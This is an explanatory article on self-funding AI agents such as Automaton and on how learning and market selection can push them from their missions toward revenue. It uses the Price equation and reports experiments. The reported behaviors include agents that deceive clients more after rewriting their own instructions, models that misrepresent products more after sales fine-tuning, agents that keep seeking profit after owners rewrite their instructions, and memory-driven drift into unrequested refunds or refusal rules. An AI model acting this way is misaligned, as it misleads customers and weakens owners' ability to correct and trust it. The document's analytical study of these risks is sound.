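# How AI agents come to seek revenue: learning within one agent and market selection among many

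## Self-funding agents and the two ways they can turn to revenue

A self-funding agent is an AI agent that pays for its computing from income it earns and stops when it cannot pay. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as browsing the web, writing and running programs, sending messages or moving money. Someone else pays for most agents and can end their work by no longer paying. A self-funding agent has its own wallet, usually a cryptocurrency wallet, because a program lacks the legal identity needed to open a bank account.

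Every self-funding agent has a founding mission, the purpose for which it was set up. That mission may be profit. If it is something else, income is only a means of keeping the agent running, and the risk is that earning replaces the mission, a process called goal displacement. This can happen through within-agent learning, in which one lasting agent changes with experience until paying work crowds out its other work. It can also happen through market selection, in which agents that earn more last longer or leave more copies and eventually make up most of the population, even if no individual agent changes.

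### The parts of a self-funding agent

The core of the agent is its model. A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that turn the text it receives into the text it produces. Its context is the text it receives, including its instructions, the recent conversation and any notes from earlier work. The same weights can produce quite different behavior in a different context, so an agent can change a good deal while its model stays the same. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. An owner who used weekly income as the score would be training the agent to earn money.

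The other parts are ordinary software. Instructions state the mission, a memory (often just a folder of text files) carries notes from one session to the next, tools let the model act, and the wallet takes in payments and pays the bill. For the agent to fund itself, expected revenue has to cover that bill, a condition that Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}$$

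The left side is the revenue the agent can expect over a chosen period, such as a week. The right side is its operating cost over the same period, which is the total spent on running the model, outside tools, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. Because the condition concerns averages, an agent can meet it and still stop after one bad week if its reserve is small. An agent that falls far short of it can run for months on a large deposit, so long survival is poor evidence that an agent funds itself.

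Designers make agents pay the bill in different ways. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a system in which a blockchain protocol debits a charge from the agent's account every cycle, whether or not the agent approves, and rejects the cycle if the balance has fallen below a floor. Its tests ran for 24 and 168 cycles and covered only spending. Earning is harder, and the largest claims about it come from the Automaton project.

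### Automaton

Conway Research's *Automaton* is open-source software that the engineer Sigil Wen launched in February 2026. When it first starts, the program creates an Ethereum wallet and begins to follow its genesis prompt, which contains its creator's initial instructions. It then runs in a loop in which the model receives its identity, balance and history, chooses an action, carries it out with its tools and receives the result. A scheduled background process called the heartbeat checks the balance between turns of the loop.

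The agent's balance determines its operating tier. In the normal tier, it uses a leading model. In the low-compute tier, it switches to a cheaper model, slows its heartbeat and drops non-essential tasks. In the critical tier, it runs the model as little as possible while, in Conway Research's words, "seeking any path to revenue". It stops when its balance reaches zero.

An Automaton that does well can also fund a child. It rents a new server, puts money in the child's wallet, writes it a genesis prompt and leaves it to run. A lineage is an agent and all the copies and modified copies descended from it. Conway Research expects "selection pressure" to determine which lineages survive. This part of the design doesn't require a language model. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes EternalSeedBox, a system whose servers spend real Bitcoin to rent commercial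 machines for their own copies. In Tierra, an older experiment, small programs competed for memory and processor time inside a simulated environment, and parasites appeared among them without anyone's guidance.

The agent can edit its own source code while it runs, and it writes and updates a description of itself in a file called SOUL.md. It is not supposed to be able to change three laws, which every child also receives. Law I forbids harm, fraud and theft, and overrides survival. Law II requires the agent to earn its existence through honest work that others choose to pay for. Law III forbids it to misrepresent its actions and gives the creator full audit rights. None of the three protects the founding mission, so an Automaton could give it up for honest, better-paid work without breaking any of them. The mission is in the genesis prompt, which Conway Research does not name among the protected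 files, while the duty to earn is in the constitution.

Only the agent's code is open. According to OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*, a commentary on the crypto exchange's website, the models, payments and servers run through Conway's closed cloud service. Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*, an investment newsletter, notes that the models are existing ones such as Claude and GPT. So an Automaton does not ordinarily retrain its model, and it keeps whatever it learns as text and code. It also depends on its host, because whoever shuts down the server can stop the agent, however much money it has. Qu and colleagues find this weakness in any self-funding agent that has not yet spread across several providers.

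### Whether such agents cover their costs

Wen's launch page announced that the first Automaton was already earning. In an interview two days later, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), he claimed that thousands of the agents were running and that the server credit he loaded, $1,000 at a time, drained within minutes. He had maxed out his own credit cards to keep up with the demand. The drained credit is evidence that the agents were spending, but it doesn't show that they earned anything. Wen was vague about what made money, arguing that an agent with a profitable strategy would not advertise it. That may be true of trading, but it leaves his claim uncheckable. Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, reported the day after the interview that nobody had yet verified whether Conway's cloud could deliver at meaningful scale. About three months after launch, SourcePulse's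 *automaton by Conway-Research* counted 4,524 stars, the bookmarks that programmers give to projects, but these measure interest in the software rather than the agents' earnings. Automaton's creator also has a command for topping up an agent's balance by hand, so even a long-lived Automaton may be running on its owner's money.

Reports from users are discouraging. *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, by vmxd, retells one user's log of a 14-day run. The post doesn't name the project, but the sales pitch it describes is Automaton's. The agent completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on running the model and earned nothing. Its goals included drafting outreach messages and compiling lists of prospects, and by the end it had reached proposal batch 265 without a customer to send any proposals to. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, posted in the name of Fortune Cat, another agent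 on Conway's cloud, put that agent's remaining credit at about $7.61 after more than 230 hours, but this figure means little unless we know how much was deposited.

Agents outside Conway have fared no better. In *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, an agent called samiopenlife reports spending $2,370 and earning $50. All five of its sales channels had failed within 40 days. *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, a news item from the vendor Enterprise DNA, may describe the same agent, far more favorably. In this account, a Japanese team gave six agents $600 each, five ran out of money, and one called Sami survived by freelancing. If Sami is samiopenlife, as the name suggests, the $600 and the $50 cover little more than a quarter of its spending over those 79 days, so somebody else paid the rest.

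Qu and colleagues think self-funding agents are possible in the near term, but they concede that there is "limited evidence" of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions. Their most encouraging example is an agent that, according to its builder, published over 2,000 blog posts and took in about $200 in a week. They also cite a vendor's figure of roughly a dollar an hour, or $168 a week, for running a cheap model. An agent with that revenue and those costs might just break even, but the two figures come from different systems, and Qu and colleagues complain that no comprehensive benchmark measures revenue and cost together.

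There is much more evidence of agents going bankrupt than of agents making a profit. *The Graveyard*, a page on build or die, a platform where agents run on deposits, lists 66 agents that have shut down. One lasted 653 cycles. Another lasted seven before its user ended it, so owners also remove agents for their own reasons. Market selection can push a population towards revenue only once some of its agents earn revenue. Until then, running out of money favours agents that spend slowly or have patient owners.

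### One outcome, two histories

An invented example shows how the two routes work when an agent earns real income. A charity sets up an agent to give tenants free legal help. Computing costs money, so the agent also sells contract reviews to small businesses. It handles 100 cases a week. Each case, free or paid, takes $2 of computing, and fixed costs are $150 a week. A paid case brings in $5, so with 30 free cases and 70 paid ones, the agent earns $350 a week, just enough to cover its costs.

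Revenue-seeking means putting earnings first where they conflict with the founding mission. Selling contract reviews to fund legal help for tenants does not meet that definition, but turning away a tenant the agent could afford to serve in order to take one more paying client does. The term describes the agent's conduct and does not imply that money is its goal, since its instructions may still begin with the charity's sentence about free legal help.

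Suppose first that the agent keeps a memory and can revise its own instructions, as an Automaton can. One week only 60 paying clients turn up and it loses $30. It writes a note that eviction cases are using up the reserve. The next week it reads the note and takes 28 tenants instead of 30, the balance rises, and it notes that too. By the tenth week, without anyone telling it to drop tenants, it takes 10 free cases and 90 paid ones, clears $100 a week, and has rewritten its instructions to take tenants when no paying clients are waiting. Qu and colleagues predict a similar but more harmful drift, in which a benign agent slides into illegal work because it pays better, though they present this as a risk and report no experiment.

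Now suppose that no agent can change. Ten charities each set up an agent with $1,000, locked instructions and no memory. Five tell their agents to take 50 free cases a week, and five tell theirs to take 10. An agent with 50 free cases takes in $250 a week and spends $350, so it runs out of money after ten weeks and stops. An agent with 10 free cases takes in $450 a week and spends $350. After ten weeks it has saved another $1,000, which it spends on starting one exact copy of itself. This round of removal and copying is one generation, however long it takes.

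To compare like with like, imagine ten of the learning agents as well, all starting at 30 free cases.

| | Ten agents that learn | Ten agents that never change |
|---|---|---|
| Free cases a week at the start | 300 (10 × 30) | 300 (5 × 50 and 5 × 10) |
| Free cases a week after ten weeks | 100 (10 × 10) | 100 (10 × 10) |
| Agents that changed their conduct | 10 | 0 |
| Agents that went bankrupt | 0 | 5 |
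| New copies | 0 | 5 |

Both columns show the same decline in cases and end with ten agents each serving ten tenants a week, so they differ only in the agents' histories. With a record of what each agent did at the start and which agent each copy came from, an accounting formula can assign a share of the decline to each route.

The two histories lead to different predictions. A new agent firmly instructed to take 50 free cases will drift away from that number if agents learn, but will keep taking 50 until it closes if they don't. Selection also requires differences among agents. If all ten unchanging agents had started at 30 free cases, they would all have broken even and the group would have stayed the same, whereas identical agents that learn can all drift together.

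Remedies differ in the same way. If the agents learned to drop the tenants, wiping their memory and restoring their original instructions brings the tenants back. This has no effect in the other population, where the ten survivors already run on their original instructions and would all pass an audit for tampering. Money would have helped there if it had arrived before the tenth week, and a shared wallet is one way to supply it. Qu and colleagues describe related agents sharing a single wallet. If the ten unchanging agents had shared one, the $500 a week that five of them gained would have covered the $500 that the other five lost, and all ten would have carried on, with 300 free cases a week between them.

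The number of free cases can also fall without learning or market selection. An Automaton in its low-compute tier is programmed to shed non-essential tasks. If it counts tenants' cases as non-essential, it will drop them in a month when money is short and take them again when money recovers, whereas a learned change would outlast the shortage.

The two routes can operate in the same system. Spore.fun, a platform where agents with wallets reproduce and compete, has combined copying with adaptation, and Automaton is designed to allow both. Automaton's agents rewrite themselves while they run, and a parent writes its child's genesis prompt. A legal-help Automaton that had spent ten weeks learning to put tenants last could write that priority into the prompt, and its child would have it from the start.

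## Separating the effect of learning from the effect of selection

The Price equation is an accounting formula that divides the change in a population's average into the part due to selection and the part due to everything else that altered its members. George Price derived it for the frequency of a gene in *Selection and Covariance* (1970) and extended it to selection of any kind in 1972. The first paper already included an example from outside genetics, a course that students with some IQs are more likely to pass than others. The average IQ of those who finish can differ from that of those who enrolled, even if nobody's IQ has changed. If IQs also change during the course, the full equation separates the effect of students dropping out from the effect of those changes.

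In the form now in common use, which Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives, the equation is

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here $z$ is any measurable trait of an agent at the start of a period, such as the share of effort it puts into earning revenue. The agent's fitness, $w$, is its number of descendants at the end of the period, including itself if it is still running. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* uses the same convention for organisms that outlive the period. An agent that survives without copying itself has a fitness of 1, and one that goes bankrupt without leaving a copy has a fitness of 0. $\Delta z$ is the average trait of an agent's descendants at the end minus the agent's own trait at the start. A bar marks a population average, so $\bar{w}$ is mean fitness and $\Delta\bar{z}$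 is the change in the mean trait. E is the average over all the agents present at the start.

The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is the average of $w \times z$ minus the product of the averages of $w$ and $z$. It is positive if agents that put more effort into revenue tend to leave more descendants, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The transmission term, E(w Δz), covers changes within agents that survive and differences between agents and their copies.

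The equation holds whatever the agents do, because it only rearranges the definition of an average. Let $q_i$ be agent $i$'s share of the starting population and $q_i' = q_i w_i/\bar{w}$ its descendants' share of the final one. If the descendants' average trait is $z_i'$, then

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \sum q_i' z_i' - \sum q_i z_i = \sum (q_i' - q_i)\,z_i + \sum q_i'\,(z_i' - z_i)$$

The sum containing $q_i' - q_i$ measures the effect of the change in shares, with every trait held at its old value. The sum containing $z_i' - z_i$ measures the effect of the changes in traits, weighted by the new shares. Multiplying both sums by $\bar{w}$ gives the Price equation.

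### A worked example

Suppose five agents put 0.4 of their effort into revenue and five put in 0.8. The low-revenue agents leave 0.8 descendants each on average, perhaps because four survive and one goes bankrupt. The high-revenue agents leave 1.2 each, perhaps because all five survive and one makes a copy. Every agent also shifts its effort towards revenue by 0.05, and the copy inherits its parent's new habits.

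| | Low-revenue agents | High-revenue agents | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at the start | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Effort on revenue at the start, $z$ | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Descendants per agent, $w$ | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Shift in effort, $\Delta z$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Agents at the end | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Effort on revenue at the end | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

The mean rises by 0.09. Since mean fitness is 1, the two terms add up to that rise directly:

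$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.4 + 1.2 \times 0.8}{2} - 1.0 \times 0.6 = 0.04$$

$$\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.05 + 1.2 \times 0.05}{2} = 0.05$$

Selection accounts for 0.04 of the rise and learning for 0.05, provided that learning is what shifted the agents.

The transmission term gives more weight to agents with more descendants. Frank (2011) points out in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* that a parent that reproduces little contributes little to the term. If only the low-revenue agents learn, and they shift by 0.10, the average shift among the ten starting agents is still 0.05. But the transmission term falls to 0.04 because the agents that changed left fewer descendants.

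The equation also distinguishes the two histories of the legal-help agents, in both of which the average fell from 30 free cases a week to 10. When the agents never changed, those taking 50 free cases had a fitness of 0 and those taking 10 had a fitness of 2, so the covariance is −20 and the transmission term is zero. When the agents learned, every fitness was 1, so the covariance is zero and the transmission term is −20.

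### The records it requires

To apply the equation to real agents, an investigator needs to know each agent's trait at the start, how many descendants it has at the end, and the traits of those descendants. Counting the descendants requires a record of parentage, because even complete snapshots of the population at the start and end don't show which agents descended from which.

In the worked example, the final snapshot has four agents at 0.45 and six at 0.85. Selection and learning together produced this snapshot, but learning alone could have produced the same one. If all ten agents had survived without making copies, and one low-revenue agent had jumped from 0.40 to 0.85 while the other nine had each risen by 0.05, the snapshot would be identical. Learning would then account for the entire 0.09 rise.

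Even good records don't show that learning caused the transmission term. Frank stresses that this term includes every force outside the selection term, even a lightning strike. For an Automaton, those forces could include a new model from the host, an owner's edit to the instructions or a temporary drop into the low-compute tier. An investigator can at least separate the contributions of surviving agents from those of new copies. In the worked example, the nine survivors contribute 0.045 to the term and the one copy contributes 0.005, which comes from a learned habit it inherited.

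The selection term has a similar weakness, because luck can create a covariance. In a population of ten, one bankruptcy unrelated to revenue-seeking will usually move the covariance away from zero. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains that biologists often remove chance by replacing the number of offspring each parent had with the number it could expect to have. Nobody can observe that expected number in a single run, but experimenters can repeat the run or compare it with one without selection, as one study of a simulated market of agents does.

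### What counts as one agent

How much of the change counts as selection and how much as transmission depends on the choice of unit. Suppose one company owns all ten agents in the worked example and pays their bills from a single wallet. If each agent is a unit, selection contributes 0.04 and transmission 0.05. If the company's whole fleet is the unit, selection contributes nothing because there is only one fleet, and transmission accounts for the full 0.09.

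Smaller units have the opposite effect. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (Borgstede, 2025) describes learning by reinforcement as selection among the behaviors of one individual. The legal-help agent that learned to drop tenants went from 30 free cases and 70 paid ones to 10 free and 90 paid. If its cases are the units, free cases have a fitness of one third and paid cases a fitness of about 1.29. Selection then accounts for the entire 0.20 fall in the share of free cases, although no agent has closed or copied itself.

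These descriptions are compatible. Frank shows that the equation also works at nested levels, so an investigator can split the fleet's 0.09 again into selection among its agents and change within each agent. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* uses the equation to compare the strength of selection under different ways of dividing a population. But comparing a study that counts fleets with one that counts agents would be misleading.

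For market selection among self-funding agents, the natural unit is whatever can go bankrupt on its own, usually a wallet. If several agents share a wallet, a nested calculation can show whether their owner is also selecting among them. The records also need a rule for deciding what counts as the same agent over time. For example, an owner may close an agent and start another with the same memory folder. If the log links the two, any difference between them goes into the transmission term, but otherwise the event looks like the death of one agent and the arrival of an unrelated one.

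### The length of the period

The split between learning and selection also depends on when the measurements begin and end. A nine-week study of the unchanging legal-help agents would show no selection, because none had yet gone bankrupt or made a copy. If the study ran one week longer, selection would account for a fall of 20 cases.

Measuring over a long period can instead hide selection. Suppose that ten identical agents start at 0.4. In the first month, five of them learn to put in 0.8, and every agent survives without making a copy. In the second month no agent learns, but the agents at 0.4 leave an average of 0.8 descendants each and those at 0.8 leave 1.2. Measured month by month, learning adds 0.20 to the mean and selection adds 0.04. When the change is measured once over both months, the whole 0.24 goes into the transmission term and none into selection, because the agents all started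 at 0.4 and fitness could not covary with their starting value.

Short periods are therefore better when agents learn quickly, as long as the study covers enough periods to include bankruptcies and copies. Investigators can divide each period's selection and transmission terms by that period's mean fitness, then add up each type of term across periods.

### Agents with no parent in the population

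The equation in its usual form requires a closed population. Rice (2020), in *Universal rules for the interaction of selection and transmission in evolution*, calls this its only simplifying assumption. A market for agents is open, since people can launch new ones at any time. If two newcomers that put 0.3 of their effort into revenue join the ten agents at the end of the worked example, the final mean is 0.625 instead of 0.69. The newcomers are a sixth of the population and their mean is 0.39 below that of the other agents, so the equation needs a separate term of −0.065 for them. Without it, an investigator might conclude that the existing agents had barely changed. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, give a more general equation that covers migration and any pattern of connections between ancestors and descendants.

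An agent can also have several parents, for example if an owner builds it from the memories of two older agents. Frank allows each parent a fractional share of such a descendant, and Borgstede extends the equation to many kinds of partial parentage. The calculation can be done, but someone still has to decide how much of the new agent came from each parent.

### How economists divide productivity growth

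Economists face almost the same problem with industries, which can become more productive because their firms improve or because better firms take business from worse ones. An industry's productivity is the average across its plants or firms, weighted by a measure of size such as share of output. Productivity growth within plants corresponds to learning, while shifts in share between plants and the closure of weak plants correspond to selection. New plants correspond to newly launched agents.

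Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, found that the multifactor productivity of American manufacturing plants grew by 10.24 percent in the average industry from 1977 to 1987. Multifactor productivity is output relative to a weighted combination of labor, capital and materials. They used two methods to divide this growth into components. The initial-share method weights each plant's improvement by its 1977 share of output and includes a separate cross term, which is positive when the plants that improve also gain share. The average-share method weights each improvement by the plant's average share in 1977 and 1987 and has no cross term.

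| Source of productivity growth | Initial-share method | Average-share method |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement within plants | 48% | 65% |
| Shifts between continuing plants | −8% | 10% |
| Cross term | 34% | none |
| Entry and exit of plants | 26% | 25% |

The two methods agree on entry and exit but differ on continuing plants because they treat the cross term differently. This term combines learning and selection, since it covers plants that improve and then win more business. The average-share method assigns half of the cross term to improvement within plants, which then accounts for 65 percent (48 plus half of 34). Price's transmission term uses the final shares, so it would include the whole cross term, and improvement within plants would account for 82 percent.

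The same ambiguity arises with agents. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses an equally exact version of the equation, in which $w$ is fitness relative to the population mean:

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z') + \mathrm{E}(z' - z)$$

This version measures selection on the descendants' traits and takes a plain average of the shifts. It gives the same answer as Price's version when every agent in the worked example shifts by 0.05. When only the low-revenue agents learn, the selection term is 0.03 and the learning term is 0.05, whereas both are 0.04 in Price's version. The difference is a cross term of −0.01. Price's version suits a population in which selection comes before learning, and this version suits one in which agents learn first. If the order is unknown, it is safest to report the cross term separately.

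Foster and colleagues also found that the results depended on how they weighted plants. For output per hour of labor, the initial-share method attributed 45 percent of growth to improvement within plants when they weighted plants by output, and 77 percent when they weighted them by hours worked. A plant that becomes more productive while cutting staff can gain output share and lose labor share. A study of agents could find a similar discrepancy between weighting them equally and weighting them by revenue. A data error that overstates a plant's output also makes the plant look both larger and more productive than it is, which creates a false cross term. The average-share method is less sensitive to such errors, though Foster and colleagues consider the initial-share method easier to interpret.

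Their results confirm that entry and exit have more influence over longer periods. Plants that closed within a year accounted for only 2 percent of employment at the start of that year, while those that closed within ten years accounted for 28 percent at the start of the decade. The contribution of improvement within plants also varied with the business cycle, from about half of productivity growth in downturns to about 80 percent in upturns under the average-share method. In a later comparison of methods, Foster, Grim and colleagues found that shifts between producers played a significant role under every method, but the size of that role varied. A single percentage for market selection among agents would call for similar caution, since it could also depend on the period, business conditions and method.

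### Why the split is not a forecast

Some biologists consider the Price equation empty because it is true by definition. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield call it "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology", and Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the advice that a football team should score more goals than its opponent. Frank agrees that it is a tautology but defends it as a way of separating selection from other causes. Gardner replies that the football advice is useful to a child who doesn't yet know how to win, and that the equation likewise defines selection without predicting how it will proceed.

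The criticism matters little for an audit of past changes, but it means the result can't simply be projected forward. Even if the agents in the worked example kept the same fitnesses and shifted by another 0.05, selection would add only about 0.037 in the next period, because high-revenue agents would already be the majority. If paying customers disappeared, the agents that depended on them might close first, and the covariance could become negative. A forecast needs a model of how experience changes an agent and how its earnings affect its survival and copying.

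## How one agent learns to put revenue first

In a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, the sociologist Robert Merton described goal displacement. Bureaucracies reward their staff for following rules, through promotion by seniority, pensions and regular pay rises. The rules are a means of serving the public, but officials whose careers depend on following them can come to value them for their own sake, so that "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". These officials go on applying a rule even when circumstances change and it no longer serves its purpose.

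In a self-funding agent, money can play the role that rules play in Merton's account, since the agent needs income to keep running. But experience can change the agent's later behavior only if it leaves a trace in the agent's context, its memory and instructions, or its model's weights. How long the change lasts depends on where the trace is.

| Location | What goes in | What changes | What survives a restart |
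|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Recent messages, actions and results | The model's responses for the rest of the run | Nothing, unless the agent saved a note |
| Memory and instructions | Notes on past cases, or a rewritten prompt | The text the model reads in each new session | The files, until someone deletes or restores them |
| Weights | Examples or attempts scored by sales or income | The model itself | The whole change, even with an empty memory and the original instructions |

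### Context within a run

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents that pursue profit as a means return to their own goal afterwards. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund with the goal of minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Its instructions were to maximize profit first, as a step towards that goal, and to return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a target, such as $5 billion under management. The agent had to look up the fund's value and notice for itself when it had reached the target. It then had ten simulated quarters to return to its goal, with explicit instructions to sell its high-emission stocks.

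Two scores, each from 0 to 1, measure the agent's drift by comparing it with a baseline run that had no profit phase. Drift through action measures how much less of its budget the agent puts into new investments in low-emission stocks. If the agent invests 60 percent and the baseline agent 80 percent, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction measures how much more of the agent's final portfolio is still in high-emission stocks than in the baseline run.

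The longer the agents had pursued profit, the more they stuck to it. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64 quarters, which took up more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and its score for action was zero in all 240 runs. The agents failed more often through inaction. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost only the right stocks but left more of the old ones unsold as the profit phase grew longer. The legal-help agent would fail in the same way if it accepted new tenants again but kept the standing business contracts that filled its week.

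These agents drifted towards profit, but the models were not especially prone to drift in that direction. In a separate test with no profit phase, agents received simulated news articles and stakeholder emails urging them to abandon their goal. When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents told to cut emissions drifted towards profit by 0.25 to 0.37, while agents told to maximize profit drifted towards lower emissions by 0.51 to 0.93. Arike and colleagues could not tell whether the models preferred low emissions or the messages favoring low emissions were more persuasive. More emphatic instructions reduced drift in both directions.

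The researchers' main explanation is that a model tends to continue the pattern in its context. When they replaced the agent's actions in the profit phase with random strings, drift grew with the number of meaningless examples. When they filled the same space with one repeated token, drift was generally much lower, so context length alone could not explain the drift. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

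These scores are out of date, since all four models are from 2024. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulation to test models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under pressure to abandon profit, every newer model kept to its goal for 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. The instructions were firmer than in the earlier test, so the results are only loosely comparable with the older scores, but GPT-4o mini still drifted under the firmer instructions.

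Goal switching remained harder. Menon and colleagues reversed the roles, making emissions cuts the temporary means and profit the real goal. Most of the newer models drifted little after the switch. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized that the goal had changed but still didn't fully follow it. The drift in this setup was away from profit, as one would expect if agents continue whatever they have been doing.

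Another of their tests more closely resembles the situation of an owner who wants to correct a revenue-seeking agent. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote its main instructions to demand lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasons step by step before answering usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. Messages in the last ten quarters also argued for profit, so the agent's history was not the only influence. Still, a long record of contrary behavior can evidently outweigh new instructions. Restarting the agent with an empty context removes that record, unless the agent has saved it or someone gives it another agent's record to continue from.

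### Memory and rewritten instructions

Many agents save cases that went well and put them back into context when a similar case comes up. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) calls the unintended changes that can follow "memory misevolution" and tests for them in sales, customer service, medicine and finance.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a customer service agent that learned from highly rated cases and began offering refunds to customers who had not asked for them. In one long trial, the change was abrupt, apparently set off by a high rating the agent received for granting an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60. The agent learned to give money away because customer ratings determined which cases counted as successes. If income had determined this instead, the same process would presumably have favored refusing refunds.

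An agent can also turn a single case into a general rule. In one scenario from *MemEvoBench* (2026), which tests for such errors, an agent reads a forum post about dishonest customers and adopts a rule to automatically refuse certain refunds when a customer's return rate exceeds 15 percent. In another, an agent approves every claim below 15 to 20 yuan without investigation because disputes take too much time. The legal-help agent generalized in a similar way when, after one bad week, it wrote a note about eviction cases using up the reserve. Repeated summarizing can make this worse. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how each summary loses detail and can change the strength of a recorded preference. After a few rounds, "Paid cases covered the bill this week" might become "prefer paid cases."

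Agents can also rewrite their own instructions. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied this in the Bidding Arena, a simulation with 50 scenarios in which two agents compete for a client's contract. Each bidder has a private profile of its true abilities, costs and timelines. The client sees only the bidders' claims, while an auditor also sees the profiles and counts the deceptive statements. GPT-4o plays both the client and the auditor.

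After a bidding session, the agent reviews the transcript, including its opponent's moves and the result. It then writes down a strategic lesson and uses it to revise its own instructions. Its weights don't change. The table gives the results for agents whose instructions didn't say whether they could deceive.

| Model | Win rate, before → after | Sessions with any deception | Turns with deception |
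|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |

Nearly every session contained deception before the agents had revised anything, so the share of deceptive turns is more informative than the share of sessions with any deception. On average, the share of deceptive turns rose from 48 to 63 percent, while the win rate rose from 6 to 37 percent. Since the win rate increased more than sixfold and deception by less than a third, other improvements in the bids may explain many of the extra wins.

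Ying and colleagues also ran versions in which they steered the agents' reflections towards honesty or deception. After honesty-guided revision, Gemini won every contract while deceiving in about 40 percent of turns, so it did not need more deception to win. However, Gemini and Kimi averaged 5.3 to 5.4 distinct deceptive claims per session after this revision, against about 3.7 after unguided revision. The researchers interpret the higher figure as rhetorical effort, but by their own definition of the measure, these agents made more deceptive claims in fewer turns.

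Instructions that survive a restart do more damage if they also work on new jobs. Ying and colleagues took strategies that agents had developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every time with deception-guided strategies, while Qwen won 67 percent of the time with its honesty-guided strategy. The experiment can't establish the researchers' conclusion that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy (one that rivals cannot displace once it is common), because each agent revised its instructions only once and strategies did not spread through a population. The simulation also leaves out reputation over time, whereas a real client who discovered a lie could hire someone else or refuse to pay.

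Restoring an agent's original description of itself may not restore its original behavior. *Layered Mutability* (2026) tested this by letting an agent build up 50 memories under an edited description, then restoring the original. The agent's replies stayed almost as far from its original ones as they had been under the edited description. The memories may have preserved the change, but almost any alteration to a model's context can change the wording of its replies. A further check gave little evidence that the memories were responsible. For GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, drift with the memories in place was only 0.97 to 1.12 times the drift after their removal. Such tests need to measure what an agent chooses, such as how many tenants it accepts, as well as how it phrases its answers.

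### Revenue as a training signal

When an owner trains a model on its most profitable work, the training changes the model's weights, so the effect remains even if every note and prompt is lost. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what else changes when a model learns to sell. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, wrote pairs of sales pitches for electronics products listed on Amazon. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty customers with different personalities, who chose between the pitches. In rejection fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model on the pitch most customers preferred and the reasoning that preceded it, and discarded the other pitch. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the customers thought of each pitch.

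The researchers then compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new products. GPT-4o checked whether the pitches misrepresented the product descriptions.

| Model | Training | Win rate against original | Pitches with misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | – | 2.28% |
| Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.60% |
| Qwen | None | – | 0.91% |
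| Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Text feedback | 50.5% | 1.27% |

In El and Zou's sales experiments with Llama, rejection fine-tuning raised sales by 6.3 percent, and text feedback raised deceptive marketing by 14.0 percent. Their summary describes the sales gain as accompanied by the rise in deception, although the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0 percent is a relative increase. Misrepresentation rose by 0.32 percentage points, or about three more pitches in 1,024.

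Misrepresentation rose in all four trained models, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. It did not rise in proportion to sales. Under rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misrepresentation increased by more than half while its sales barely changed. In similar experiments with election messages and social media posts, the results were mostly worse than in sales. Qwen's and Llama's social media posts both gained engagement after text feedback, but the rate of disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent for Qwen and fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent for Llama.

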